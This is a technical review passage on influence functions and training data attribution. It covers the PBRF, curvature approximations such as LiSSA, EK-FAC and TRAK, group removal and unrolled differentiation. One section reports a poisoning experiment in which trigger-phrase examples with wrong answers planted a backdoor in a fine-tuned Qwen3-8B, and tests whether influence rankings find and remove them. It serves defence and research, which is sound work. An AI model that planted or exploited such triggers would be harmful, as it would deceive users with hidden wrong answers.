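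But the objective leaves out some of what people mean by influence. If the network fits a training example perfectly under squared error, the gradient of the example's loss is zero, so its PBRF influence on every query is also zero, even if the network learned something from it that it could not have learned elsewhere. With cross-entropy, the gradient never quite reaches zero, but it becomes small as the predicted probability of the correct label approaches one. A low score can therefore mean either that the network learned little from the example or that it fits the example closely.

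The PBRF is better justified as a standard for testing algorithms. Previously, developers of faster methods for inverting the curvature matrix had no well-defined target to measure them against, since retraining mixes the algorithm's errors with all three gaps. With the PBRF, they can measure the numerical error directly. Bae and colleagues add that computing the PBRF doesn't require extra regularization or training to convergence. Researchers later used it to check influence estimates for large language models.

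Evidence that influence estimates are useful has to come from tests whose outcome doesn't depend on the PBRF. For example, Schioppa and colleagues corrected a model's wrong predictions by taking a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples. Researchers can check whether such a correction worked by looking at the model's predictions, whichever response function the influence scores approximate.

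## Which uses depend on predicting the effect of removal

Influence estimates that poorly predict the result of retraining can still be good enough for some uses. Someone looking for wrong labels in a dataset needs a list that ranks them near the top, and can then check each example by eye. Deleting a person's records, however, requires knowing what the model would have been like without them, and the only way to check that estimate is to retrain.

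| Use | What the user needs to know | Does it require predicting removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mislabelled examples | Which examples to inspect first | No, a useful ranking is enough |
| Correcting one wrong prediction | Which examples to fine-tune the current model on | No, only the effect of a few more training steps |
| Filtering out a behaviour | Which group of examples to leave out of the next training run | Yes, for the group as a whole |
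| Deleting data | What the model would be like if it had never seen the data | Yes |
| Crediting data owners | How much worse the model would be without each owner's data | Yes, including the size of the effect |

Crediting data owners is the most demanding use, because payments depend on the size of each effect as well as its rank. If the estimates were half the true effect for photographs and correct for text, photographers would receive half of what they were owed relative to writers.

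### Mismatched questions and approximation errors

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, break a question about influence into three choices. The first is the behaviour to measure, such as the loss on a query. The second is the intervention, such as removing an example or giving it more weight. The third is the counterfactual training process that turns the changed data into a changed model, such as retraining from scratch or taking a single gradient step. If two methods differ in any of these choices, they estimate different quantities, as in the gaps that Bae and colleagues measured. A difference between their estimates shows an approximation error only if all three choices match.

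To measure how much the choices matter, Li and colleagues used a model for which influence functions should work. They trained a regularized logistic regression, which has a single minimum, on 20,000 FashionMNIST images until its gradient was practically zero. Neither multiple minima nor early stopping can therefore explain a disagreement. They then changed one choice at a time and used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings of 1,000 training images for each query. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

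Measuring the query's raw class score (its logit) instead of its loss gave a τ of 0.408, so the two rankings agreed on about 70% of pairs. Both rankings used the exact result of one gradient step, so neither is wrong. They differ because a class's score can rise without changing the loss if the scores of all the other classes rise by the same amount.

Changing the intervention had less effect. Removing an image and giving it an extra weight of 0.00001 produced rankings with a τ of 0.980. With an extra weight of 0.1, τ fell to 0.771. That agreement is still surprisingly high, because a weight of 0.1 is equivalent to 2,000 extra copies of the image if the training loss is an average.

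The rankings disagreed most when the training process varied. One gradient step and full re-optimization gave almost unrelated rankings (τ = 0.043). This comparison is less clean because Li and colleagues computed the effect of re-optimization with a damped inverse Hessian. But damping moves the re-optimization ranking towards the one-step ranking, so it is unlikely to have caused the disagreement.

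In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ranking images by the effect of removing them and by the effect of upweighting them gave a τ close to zero. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the interventions, but the signs of the scores suggest another cause. After they reversed the sign of one set of scores so that the two sets should agree, the signs matched for only 5% to 11% of images. If the network had not converged, continued training could explain this mismatch, because it would shift both sets of scores similarly and reversing one set would make the shifts opposite. This would be another instance of the non-convergence gap, although a shared shift alone would not scramble the ranking.

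Whether a discrepancy reflects a mismatched question or an approximation error also depends on what the user wants. The difference between the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) and retraining is a mismatch for a researcher comparing algorithms, but an error for someone who has to delete data.

### Finding mislabelled examples

Bae and colleagues tested the least demanding use in an appendix. They changed 10% of the labels in MNIST and ranked the training images by *self-influence*, the estimated effect of removing an image on the loss for that same image:

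(1/N) ∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).

An image's self-influence is never negative, and it is large if the image has a large gradient in directions that the rest of the data constrains weakly. A 7 labeled "1" is likely to score highly, because the other 7s train the network to predict "7" and little except the image's own loss favors "1".

About 60% of the mislabelled images were in the top 10% of the ranking. Since 10% of all the images were mislabelled, about 60% of the images in that top 10% were mislabelled too. A person checking them would find wrong labels about six times as often as by checking images at random.

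The scores could produce this result without predicting the effect of retraining, so it is weak evidence that they do predict it. Mislabelled images also tend to have high training loss, so ranking by loss alone might find many of them.

Li and colleagues instead ranked 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them mislabelled, by how much each one harmed a ResNet-18's predictions on 5,000 other images with verified labels. They estimated the harm with LiSSA, the inverse-Hessian solver that Bae and colleagues used, and with TracIn, which adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints of the training run. The table gives the share of the top-ranked 10% that was mislabelled.

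| Behaviour measured on the verified images | LiSSA | TracIn |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 65.1% | 53.7% |
| Score of the correct class | 49.2% | 83.1% |
| Margin over the highest other class | 78.1% | 70.4% |

The choice of behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of method, and the behaviour that worked best for one method was the worst or second best for the other. A user can find the right combination by deliberately mislabelling some examples and checking which ranking recovers them, but can't work it out from theory.

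Li and colleagues also removed the top-ranked 10% and retrained. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points for TracIn with the class score and by 2.2 points for LiSSA with the margin, while removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7 points. Smaller differences are hard to interpret because run-to-run variation or something else about the retraining can probably shift these figures by a point or two. For example, removing a random 1% lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, more than removing a random 10%.

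### The objection that influence functions lose their purpose

The remaining uses are open to the objection that influence functions lose their purpose if they don't approximate leave-one-out retraining, since they became popular as a substitute for it that needs less compute. Agreement with the PBRF does not resolve this objection, because making a network fit an example less well is different from never having trained it on that example.

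Suppose an image classifier learned a stripe-detecting feature from a single photograph of a zebra and now also uses it to recognize tigers. Raising the loss on that photograph would change the classifier's predictions for zebras, but the penalty for changing its other predictions would preserve the feature. A classifier trained without the photograph, however, might never have developed it.

One argument for trying influence functions is that the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is related to the effect of removal but takes far less compute to estimate. Another is that the alternatives for large networks have similar problems. Neither argument is evidence that the influence estimates are correct.

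Researchers can use influence scores to form hypotheses about which changes to the training data would change a behaviour, then test them by making the changes and retraining. If a score is misleading, they waste one experiment. Some evidence suggests that these hypotheses can be good. Influence estimates have had some success in predicting the outputs of models trained on random halves of the data, and researchers correctly inferred from them that language models which learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A".

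These replies work for exploratory research, where a later experiment settles the question, but not for deleting data or assigning credit, where the estimate is usually the final answer.

### Why predictions fade with further training

After examining five assumptions behind influence functions, Schioppa and colleagues defend the narrower claim that the method predicts what will happen over the next few training steps.

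Two of the assumptions are that the loss is convex and that its Hessian has no zero eigenvalues. Convexity is unnecessary, because the implicit function theorem also works around a single stationary point. Schioppa and colleagues extend the argument to models that have not converged, by following the nearby point where the changed loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at the trained parameters. If the Hessian has no inverse, one can hold the parameters fixed along the flat directions and apply the same argument to the remaining directions. In all of these cases, retraining may still end at a different point from the one the argument describes.

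The next two assumptions concern the path of training. Ordinary influence functions ignore it. TracIn includes it, but treats each step's contribution as independent of the others. Schioppa and colleagues derived the missing term. Let rₜ be the derivative of the parameters after t steps with respect to the weight removed from z, and let ηₜ be the learning rate. Then

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) − ηₜ Hₜ rₜ.

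TracIn leaves out the last term, which carries the effect of earlier steps forward. Once the parameters have moved, the gradients on all the other examples change too. This is the step-by-step version of the differential equation that led to the influence function for a single training run.

TracIn ignores curvature, so its estimate can be far too large or far too small. For example, if z always has a gradient of 1 along one direction and training runs for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, TracIn gives a derivative of 10. The true derivative settles at 1 if the curvature is 1, because the other examples pull the parameters back, but grows to about 21,000 if the curvature is −1.

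The fifth assumption, which Schioppa and colleagues could not repair, is that the final parameters change linearly with the example's weight. They proved that the distance between the original run and the changed run is at most

C ε S (1 + exp(2AS)),

where S is the sum of the learning rates so far, C reflects how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can vary. The exponential makes this bound very loose if training is long, so they also measured the distance. They continued training from an intermediate checkpoint with extra weight on 16 examples, using the same batches in the same order. The distance did grow exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly.

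Exponential growth alone doesn't make an influence estimate wrong. In the example with a curvature of −1, the difference grows exponentially but stays proportional to ε. The growth rates are better evidence that the response is nonlinear, because they ranged from 30 to 130 per unit of S, depending on ε. If the response were linear, doubling ε would double the distance at every step and leave the growth rate unchanged.

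Schioppa and colleagues then tested the predictions directly. They computed influence scores for 32 training examples and 16 queries at a checkpoint, reduced the weight of one training example at a time, and continued training. After each step, they correlated the scores with the actual changes in loss. For BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily. Differences in random batches can't explain the decline, because each pair of runs used the same batches.

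They conclude that influence functions should not be judged by retraining from scratch. That is reasonable advice for someone who wants to adjust the current model, but it means accepting that influence functions do not reliably predict the effect of deletion, which other users need to know.

### Correcting errors with a few training steps

If influence estimates hold for a few training steps, they should be usable for corrections made within those steps. Schioppa and colleagues took queries that a model had misclassified and tried to correct each one within 50 fine-tuning steps. In one version, they trained on the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, after changing their labels to the query's correct label. In the other, they trained on the 50 examples that most opposed the prediction, with their labels unchanged. As a baseline, they relabelled random training examples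 whose label matched the wrong prediction.

Both versions did much better than the baseline for BERT, whose task had only two classes. On CIFAR-10, training on the opposing examples was ineffective because only 54% of them had the label needed for the query. Relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by an average of 2% over the baseline and reduced the number of steps by 6%.

The BERT result shows that influence scores can find examples that change a prediction quickly, but not that these examples caused the error. Most labels in both datasets were already correct, so relabelling the supporting examples usually meant training the model on false labels. The small gain on CIFAR-10 also suggests that relabelling almost any examples of the predicted class produces most of the effect there.

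### Removing groups of examples

Deletion, credit and filtering usually involve groups of examples, such as all the records of one patient or all the articles of one publisher. The standard way to estimate the effect of removing a group is to sum its members' scores, but this fails if the examples are redundant.

Suppose a model has a weight w that only two training examples use, and these examples are duplicates. Each has the loss ½(w − 1)², and a small penalty pulls w towards zero. Apart from the factor 1/N, the part of the training loss that involves w is

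½(w − 1)² + ½(w − 1)² + 0.05w².

The objective has its minimum at w = 2/2.1, or 0.952. Removing one duplicate moves the minimum only to 1/1.1, or 0.909, because the remaining duplicate has nearly the same effect as both together. Removing both moves it to zero.

| Method | Change in w, one duplicate removed | Change in w, both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −0.043 | −0.952 |
| Influence function | −0.023 | −0.045 |
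| Rescaled influence function | −0.043 | −0.087 |
| Newton step | −0.043 | −0.952 |

The influence function predicts less than 5% of the effect of removing both duplicates. Even their exact leave-one-out results would add up to only −0.087. A publisher that owned both duplicates would receive credit for less than a tenth of what its article contributed.

The other two methods in the table account for the curvature lost when examples are removed. A *Newton step* divides the group's total gradient by the curvature that remains, which is 1.1 without one duplicate and 0.1 without both. It is exact here because the loss is quadratic, but it needs a new matrix inversion for every group. *Rescaled influence functions*, which Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed in 2025, take a Newton step for each example separately and add up the results. This corrects the scores for single examples and keeps them easy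 to add up, but the sum doesn't reflect that the second duplicate matters more once the first is gone. Choi and colleagues cite a later analysis in which Rubinstein and Hopkins found conditions under which a Newton step is substantially more accurate than an influence function for convex problems.

The correction by Choi and colleagues, which rescales the estimate for each cluster in a group, lies between these methods. In the duplicates example, one cluster is enough, and the correction multiplies the influence estimate by 21 to get the correct value, −0.952.

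Splitting a group also reveals effects that cancel when its members' scores are summed. Choi and colleagues took random groups, each a tenth of MNIST, and divided each into two clusters. The two clusters usually affected the ten digits in unrelated ways, and in one group they had opposite effects on several digits. Greater variance in the members' scores was linked to larger errors in the summed estimate, most strongly in small groups. In groups of 1% of the data, the median rank correlation between the variance and the squared error was 0.865 for logistic regression, 0.701 for an MLP and 0.525 for a ResNet-9. In groups of 50%, all three correlations were below 0.15, so the variance is little help in predicting errors for the largest removals.

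With two clusters, the median R² for the MLP reached 0.995. A version that needed less computation because it ignored some of the interactions between clusters reached 0.994. Clustering the examples by their raw gradients cut the clustering time for one group from about 59 seconds to 0.3 seconds, with little effect on accuracy. But Choi and colleagues measured accuracy against the PBRF, so their correction has not been tested as a prediction of the results of retraining without the group.

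Li and colleagues did retrain when they tested filtering out a behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of these, a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context with a wrong answer. The fine-tuned model gave the wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions with the same trigger and context. They then ranked the training examples with several methods, removed the top 500 and fine-tuned again.

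When TracIn measured the score of the wrong answer, 84% of the removed examples were poisoned, and the attack's success rate fell to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when all the poisoned examples were removed. Only about half of the removed examples were poisoned when TracIn measured the loss on the whole response, and the success rate averaged 56.3%, with large differences between runs. The comparison did not include LiSSA, so it does not show how well an inverse-Hessian estimate would have done.

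The effect of removing poisoned examples was far from additive. Filtering with one gradient-similarity ranking removed about 110 of the 500 poisoned examples and lowered the attack's success rate by just over one percentage point. Filtering with another version of TracIn removed about 370 and lowered it by 76 points. If the effect had been proportional to the number removed, the second drop would have been only about 5 points. The model evidently needed only some of the poisoned examples to learn the attack. A perfectly accurate leave-one-out estimate of the effect on the success rate would therefore give almost every poisoned example a score near zero, even though together they caused the whole behaviour.

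## Approximating the curvature matrix in large networks

Influence estimates require the inverse of a curvature matrix, and in a large network this matrix is too big to store. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, and storing them at four bytes each would take four million terabytes. By Koh and Liang's count, inverting the matrix would take on the order of 10²⁷ operations, or about 30,000 years at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The Gauss-Newton Hessian G is the same size.

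However, an influence estimate needs only the product of the inverse with a gradient. For a gradient v, this product is the vector x that solves

(G + λI) x = v.

Researchers call x an *inverse-Hessian-vector product*, even when they use G in place of the Hessian. If v is the query's gradient, the system has to be solved only once per query, but scoring the training examples still requires each one's gradient. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining.

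A solver can work without storing G, using only products of the form Gx. Since G is the average of JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ over the training examples, one can compute Gx by multiplying x by Jᵢ, then Bᵢ, then Jᵢᵀ for each example and averaging the results. Jᵢx is the rate at which the outputs on example i change as the parameters move along x. Bᵢ is a small matrix, and backpropagation (the standard algorithm for computing gradients) can multiply by Jᵢᵀ. Each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient, so the running time depends mainly on how many products the solver needs.

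### Conjugate gradients and LiSSA

The solution x also minimizes ½xᵀ(G + λI)x − vᵀx. *Conjugate gradients* finds this minimum by moving in one direction at a time, choosing each direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. The number of steps needed depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of G + λI. If the eigenvalues of G run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.001, the ratio is about 1,000, and the standard bound guarantees that 84 steps reduce the error to 1% of its initial value. But new steps avoid undoing earlier progress only if the matrix stays the same, so every step must use the full training set. According to Grosse and colleagues, this is why researchers use the method less often for influence estimates in neural networks.

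*LiSSA* (the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) can use a new random batch at every step. It relies on the series 1/c = 1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + …, which holds for any c between 0 and 2. For c = 0.5 the terms are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. LiSSA applies the same series to a matrix. It starts from r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁,

where G̃ is an estimate of G from one batch, and α is a constant small enough that no eigenvalue of α(G̃ + λI) exceeds 1. Each repetition adds one term to the series. Apart from noise in the batches, αrⱼ approaches (G + λI)⁻¹v. With the eigenvalues above, it takes about 4,600 steps to reduce the error to 1%, though each step needs only a small batch.

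Stopping the series early acts like extra damping. In a direction with curvature h, J steps multiply the gradient by

(1 − (1 − α(h + λ))^(J+1)) / (h + λ)

instead of 1/(h + λ). The table shows the effect for α = 1, λ = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps.

| Curvature h | Exact inverse | LiSSA after 1,000 steps | Damping with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 953 | 0.00105 |
| 0.001 | 909 | 607 | 0.00065 |
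| 0.1 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 0.0001 |

In a completely flat direction, truncation has the same effect as multiplying the damping λ by ten, but where the curvature is 0.1 it adds no damping. Because the effect depends on the curvature, the truncated estimate doesn't correspond exactly to the PBRF for any single λ.

In Bae and colleagues' networks, this solver error was small compared with the three gaps. Running time is a greater obstacle in larger models, because LiSSA often needs thousands of steps and must be rerun for every query.

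### K-FAC and EK-FAC

*Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (K-FAC) replaces G with a simpler matrix that one can invert once and reuse for every query. It first treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block of G for each layer.

If a layer multiplies a vector a of M inputs by a P × M weight matrix, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is δaᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's P outputs. For cross-entropy, G is the average outer product of the model's gradient with itself if one samples the labels from the model's predictions. Using the training labels instead gives a different matrix, the *empirical Fisher*, which Grosse and colleagues say has less favourable properties.

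The layer's block of G is the average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (δδᵀ). The symbol ⊗ stands for the *Kronecker product*, which replaces each entry of the left-hand matrix with that entry times the whole right-hand matrix. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (δδᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ S,

where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of δδᵀ. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so one only has to invert an M × M matrix and a P × P matrix.

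K-FAC's use of separate averages is accurate if the inputs and gradients are independent. Suppose a layer has one weight, and the input a and gradient δ are both 2 for half the examples and both zero for the other half. The true curvature is the average of a²δ², which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of δ² and gets 2 × 2 = 4. If instead half the examples had a = 2 and δ = 0, and the other half had a = 0 and δ = 2, the true curvature would be zero and K-FAC would still give 4.

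*Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC* (EK-FAC) keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each of them, so it would get both of these cases right. The calculation for each layer is as follows.

1. Run the model on training inputs, draw labels from its predictions and record a and δ. Average aaᵀ to get A, and δδᵀ to get S.
2. Take A ⊗ S as a first approximation to the layer's block of G, without writing it out.
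3. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, and store them as the columns of two matrices, Q and R. Each eigenvector of A ⊗ S combines one column of Q with one column of R, so these two matrices describe all MP directions.
4. Run the model again with sampled labels. Rotate each gradient into the new directions by computing Rᵀ(δaᵀ)Q, then square its entries and average them over the examples. This gives Λ, a P × M table of corrected eigenvalues.
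5. To multiply the damped inverse by a query's gradient V, rotate V in the same way, divide each entry by the corresponding entry of Λ plus λ, and rotate the result back.

The result of the last step is

R [(Rᵀ V Q) ⊘ (Λ + λ)] Qᵀ,

where ⊘ means division entry by entry. This agrees with the formula in Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*. The preprint by Grosse and colleagues has some of the transposes the wrong way round. Only the last step depends on the query.

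Language models need a further adjustment. A transformer applies the same weights to every token (a word or piece of a word), so the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of δaᵀ over the tokens. If the T tokens in a sequence contributed independently, the curvature would be T times that of a single token, and if they all contributed the same gradient, it would be T² times. For a sequence of 512 tokens, these estimates differ by a factor of 512, and which one is right probably varies by direction. Grosse and colleagues compute A and S as if the tokens were independent, then use the full summed gradients to measure the corrected eigenvalues. This gives the right average curvature along each direction, but the directions may still be wrong.

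### What EK-FAC saves and what it discards

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights. Its exact block of G has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, or 18,000 terabytes at four bytes each. EK-FAC stores Q, R and Λ, which together have 352 million entries and take up 1.4 gigabytes. That is about 13 million times smaller than the full block but 5.25 times as large as the weights. For a square layer, EK-FAC stores three times as many entries as there are weights. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved more memory by splitting each layer's block into smaller blocks.

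EK-FAC drops the curvature entries that link different layers, which can distort influence estimates. For example, in a network with two weights and output w₂w₁x, where x and both weights equal 1, every entry of the 2 × 2 matrix G is 1 for squared error. The gradient of any loss on the output points along (1, 1), since raising either weight has the same effect, and the curvature in this direction is 2. Dropping the entries that link the two weights leaves a curvature of 1 in every direction, so with little damping the influence estimate doubles. This factor is the same for every example here and wouldn't change their ranking, but in a real network it can vary between examples.

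Within a layer, EK-FAC also captures only part of the dependence between inputs and gradients. Its corrected eigenvalues restore the average curvature along each of K-FAC's directions, but the true eigenvectors may be mixtures of these directions, and EK-FAC ignores the cross terms between them.

An iterative solver can repair these errors. Starting from an EK-FAC solution x, the solver computes the shortfall v − (G + λI)x, multiplies it by the EK-FAC inverse, and adds a fraction of the result to x. It stops changing x only when the shortfall is zero, so errors in EK-FAC affect the speed but not the final answer. ASTRA combines EK-FAC with LiSSA-style iterations in this way. According to *Better Hessians Matter*, it reduces the number of iterations and improves attribution accuracy over EK-FAC alone.

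### Gradient similarity and random projections

Replacing the curvature matrix with the identity matrix takes the least computation, but it reduces the influence estimate to plain gradient similarity. A method that includes curvature can still produce almost the same scores as gradient similarity. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate a vision-language model's curvature using the empirical Fisher on a limited set of examples. A matrix built from the gradients of n examples has no curvature outside the directions those gradients span. In the remaining directions, the damped inverse only divides the query's gradient by the damping constant λ. As a result, the inverse barely changed the gradient's direction (alignment 0.987). Doubling the number of examples increased the share of the gradient within the spanned directions by a factor of only about 1.3.

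A random projection multiplies a gradient with d entries by a random matrix to give a vector with only k entries, and it approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. For two gradients of norm 1 and k = 4,096, the typical error in the dot product is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, which is small enough to detect a similarity of 0.1 but not one of 0.001. The projected gradients of a million examples take up 16 gigabytes, so one can store them and reuse them for new queries. One can also invert a k × k curvature matrix directly.

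TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), uses such projections. Tong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings*, analyse three of its steps. TRAK first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, so that the gradient of the output on each example serves as a list of features. It then projects these features to a vector φ of length k. Finally, it estimates the effect of removing example i on the output for a query q as

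ℓ′ᵢ φ_qᵀ K⁻¹ φᵢ / (1 − ℓ″ᵢ φᵢᵀ K⁻¹ φᵢ), with K = Σⱼ ℓ″ⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The denominator is the leverage correction 1 − v from Cook's formula for linear regression. In practice, Park and colleagues leave it out and set ℓ″ to 1 in K, because neither change had much effect on their results. TRAK also averages over several trained models and shrinks small scores towards zero.

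TrackStar, which has been used on pretraining data, also compresses the gradients. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) describes its curvature matrix as block-diagonal, estimated from outer products of the compressed gradients. The matrix includes gradients from the queries as well as the training examples, so directions that many queries share get less weight. TrackStar also scales each gradient to length 1 after the curvature correction. This stops a few examples with huge gradients from dominating every ranking, but it also means that the score no longer estimates a change in loss. TrackStar can therefore give the top rank to an example that the model fits almost perfectly, even though that example's PBRF influence is close to zero.

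### How accurate the approximations are

Bao and colleagues compared several of these methods on a small language model, analysing about 1.6 million of its parameters. They used ten queries with 500 candidate training examples each. To save compute, they used influence estimates from conjugate gradients as the reference instead of the LDS or the PBRF. The comparison therefore measures how well each method solves the linear system, not how well it predicts retraining.

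| Method | Spearman correlation with conjugate gradients | Preparation time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | – | none | 914 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.013 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

EK-FAC takes less total time than conjugate gradients from the fifth query on, and less than LiSSA from the first. Its correlation of 0.612 is the highest in the table, but it still orders many pairs of examples differently from the reference. Some of the disagreement may come from the reference. LiSSA and conjugate gradients should converge to the same answer if they use the same damping, so their correlation of 0.518 suggests that at least one of them stopped too early or that their settings differed.

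TRAK's correlation of 0.013 is compatible with its good results in Park and colleagues' retraining tests. Bao and colleagues ran TRAK on a set of models trained on random subsets of the data, whereas conjugate gradients gave the influence in a single model.

*Better Hessians Matter* compares influence estimates with the results of retraining, using the LDS. The experiments used small tanh networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, the researchers drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks on each. They computed influence estimates with the exact Hessian and with four increasingly rough approximations. They also measured each approximation's numerical error by multiplying a gradient by the approximate inverse Hessian and then by the exact Hessian, and checking how far the result was from the original gradient.

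More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The Hessian did at least as well as G, followed by G without the links between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC, in that order. For networks with eight layers of 16 units, the table shows each step's share of the total increase in error and the total loss of LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC.

| Approximation step | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
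|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to G | 4% | 3% | 0% | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | 27% | 51% | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 58% | 41% | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The paper's abstract attributes most of the error and most of the loss in attribution quality to K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues. The results support this for the numerical error in most settings, but not for the LDS, because moving from EK-FAC to K-FAC never accounted for more than 46% of the LDS loss in any network tested. An approximation that adds a small numerical error can lower the LDS more than one that adds a large error. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with G caused only 4% of the error but 72% of the LDS loss.

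Replacing H with G also brings the estimate closer to the PBRF, since G is the exact curvature of the PBRF's prediction penalty. Early in training, the replacement can therefore make a method better at estimating the PBRF but worse at predicting the effect of retraining. As training continued, the difference between H and G shrank, and the LDS scores of all five methods moved closer together.

It is unclear whether this ordering holds in large language models. The experiments used no damping. Damping would make the matrices more alike and probably narrow the differences between methods. The links between layers grew much stronger with depth, which is a bad sign for deep models. But theoretical work on networks with one hidden layer suggests that the links between blocks of parameters weaken as the number of classes grows, and a language model has tens of thousands of classes, one for each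 token. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction when they attributed pretraining data, so they used plain K-FAC.

Tong and colleagues compared TRAK with exact leave-one-out refitting. They prove that the linear approximation can produce errors as large as the influence itself, while the leave-one-out formula adds almost none. Rankings can still be partly correct despite such errors because the true influences differ so much in size. If β is the vector of true parameters and there are n training examples, an example's influence on itself is on the order of ‖β‖²/n, while its influence on an unrelated query is at most about ‖β‖/n. With ‖β‖ = 100, the first is about 100 times the second. Errors that halve or double individual scores would then change the order among unrelated examples without moving them above the related one. But an example's influence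 on itself is an extreme case, and the training examples that matter for a real query may stand out much less.

Their main test on real data used logistic regression on CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, a model with 1,728 parameters. Across 100 training and 100 test images, the linear approximation's scores had a correlation of 0.916 with the exact effects. The approximation found the correct top training image for 68 of the 100 test images but never reproduced the top five in the right order. On average, its top ten contained 74% of the true top ten. It therefore preserves the broad ranking but not the exact order. The test used neither the random projection nor a deep network.

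The projection harms the estimates more. Leverages add up to the number of features, so projecting from d features to k reduces the average leverage to k/d of its previous value. Tong and colleagues give a lower bound on how much of an example's estimated self-influence remains after projection, and this bound also scales with k/d. In a simulation with d = 200 and k = 50, the scores of related and unrelated examples were already hard to tell apart.

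According to their theory, k must be much larger than d/‖β‖² to find influential examples reliably. The theory also assumes that ‖β‖² is smaller than n, so k must be well above d/n. For a billion parameters and 50,000 training examples, that means a k well above 20,000. Real networks may need fewer projections if their gradients lie mostly in far fewer than d directions, which would help explain TRAK's good results in retraining tests.

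## Methods that follow the training run or sample nearby models

Even an exact inverse of the curvature matrix describes a network only at its final parameters. It does not capture when the network saw an example, the learning rate at that point, or how much training followed. *Unrolled differentiation* instead treats the whole training run as one computation whose inputs include a weight for each training example, and differentiates the result with respect to those weights.

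### Two training steps by hand

Take a model with one parameter θ and the loss ½(θ − t)² on an example with target t. Training starts at 0, uses a learning rate of 0.5 and takes two steps, the first on an example z with target 6 and the second on an example y with target 2:

θ₁ = 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 6) = 3

θ₂ = 3 − 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 2.5

Let δ be the share of z's weight that we remove, so that δ = 1 removes z completely. The first step now ends at 3 − 3δ. The gradient on y is then 1 − 3δ, so the second step ends at

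θ₂ = (3 − 3δ) − 0.5 × (1 − 3δ) = 2.5 − 1.5δ.

The first step moves the parameter by −3δ, and the second undoes half of that because y pulls the parameter back towards 2. As in the recursion Schioppa and colleagues derived, a step with learning rate η and curvature h multiplies any earlier change by 1 − ηh. If the loss on y had a curvature of −1, the factor would be 1.5 and the final change −4.5δ. The calculation works equally well in that case because it doesn't require a convex loss or a minimum.

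The order of the examples matters too. If training used y first, θ would go to 1 and then to 3.5, and removing z would change the result by −2.5, because no later step would undo any of z's effect. The influence function gives −1.75 when z comes first and −1.25 when it comes last, so it wrongly makes z more influential when it comes first. This happens because it uses z's gradient at the final parameter, which is smaller when z comes last because training has just moved θ towards 6.

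For a network trained in batches of B examples, the final parameters change with δ at the rate

Σₖ (ηₖ/B) Pₖ ∇L(z, θₖ).

The sum runs over the steps k whose batch contained z, and Pₖ is the product of the factors I − ηⱼHⱼ for all later steps j, with the latest step on the left. Computing this forwards would require tracking a separate vector for every training example. Working backwards from the query's gradient gives the derivatives for all the examples in one pass, but requires the parameters from every step. Storing these for a model with 100 million parameters trained for 30,000 steps would take 12 terabytes. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters.

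### SOURCE

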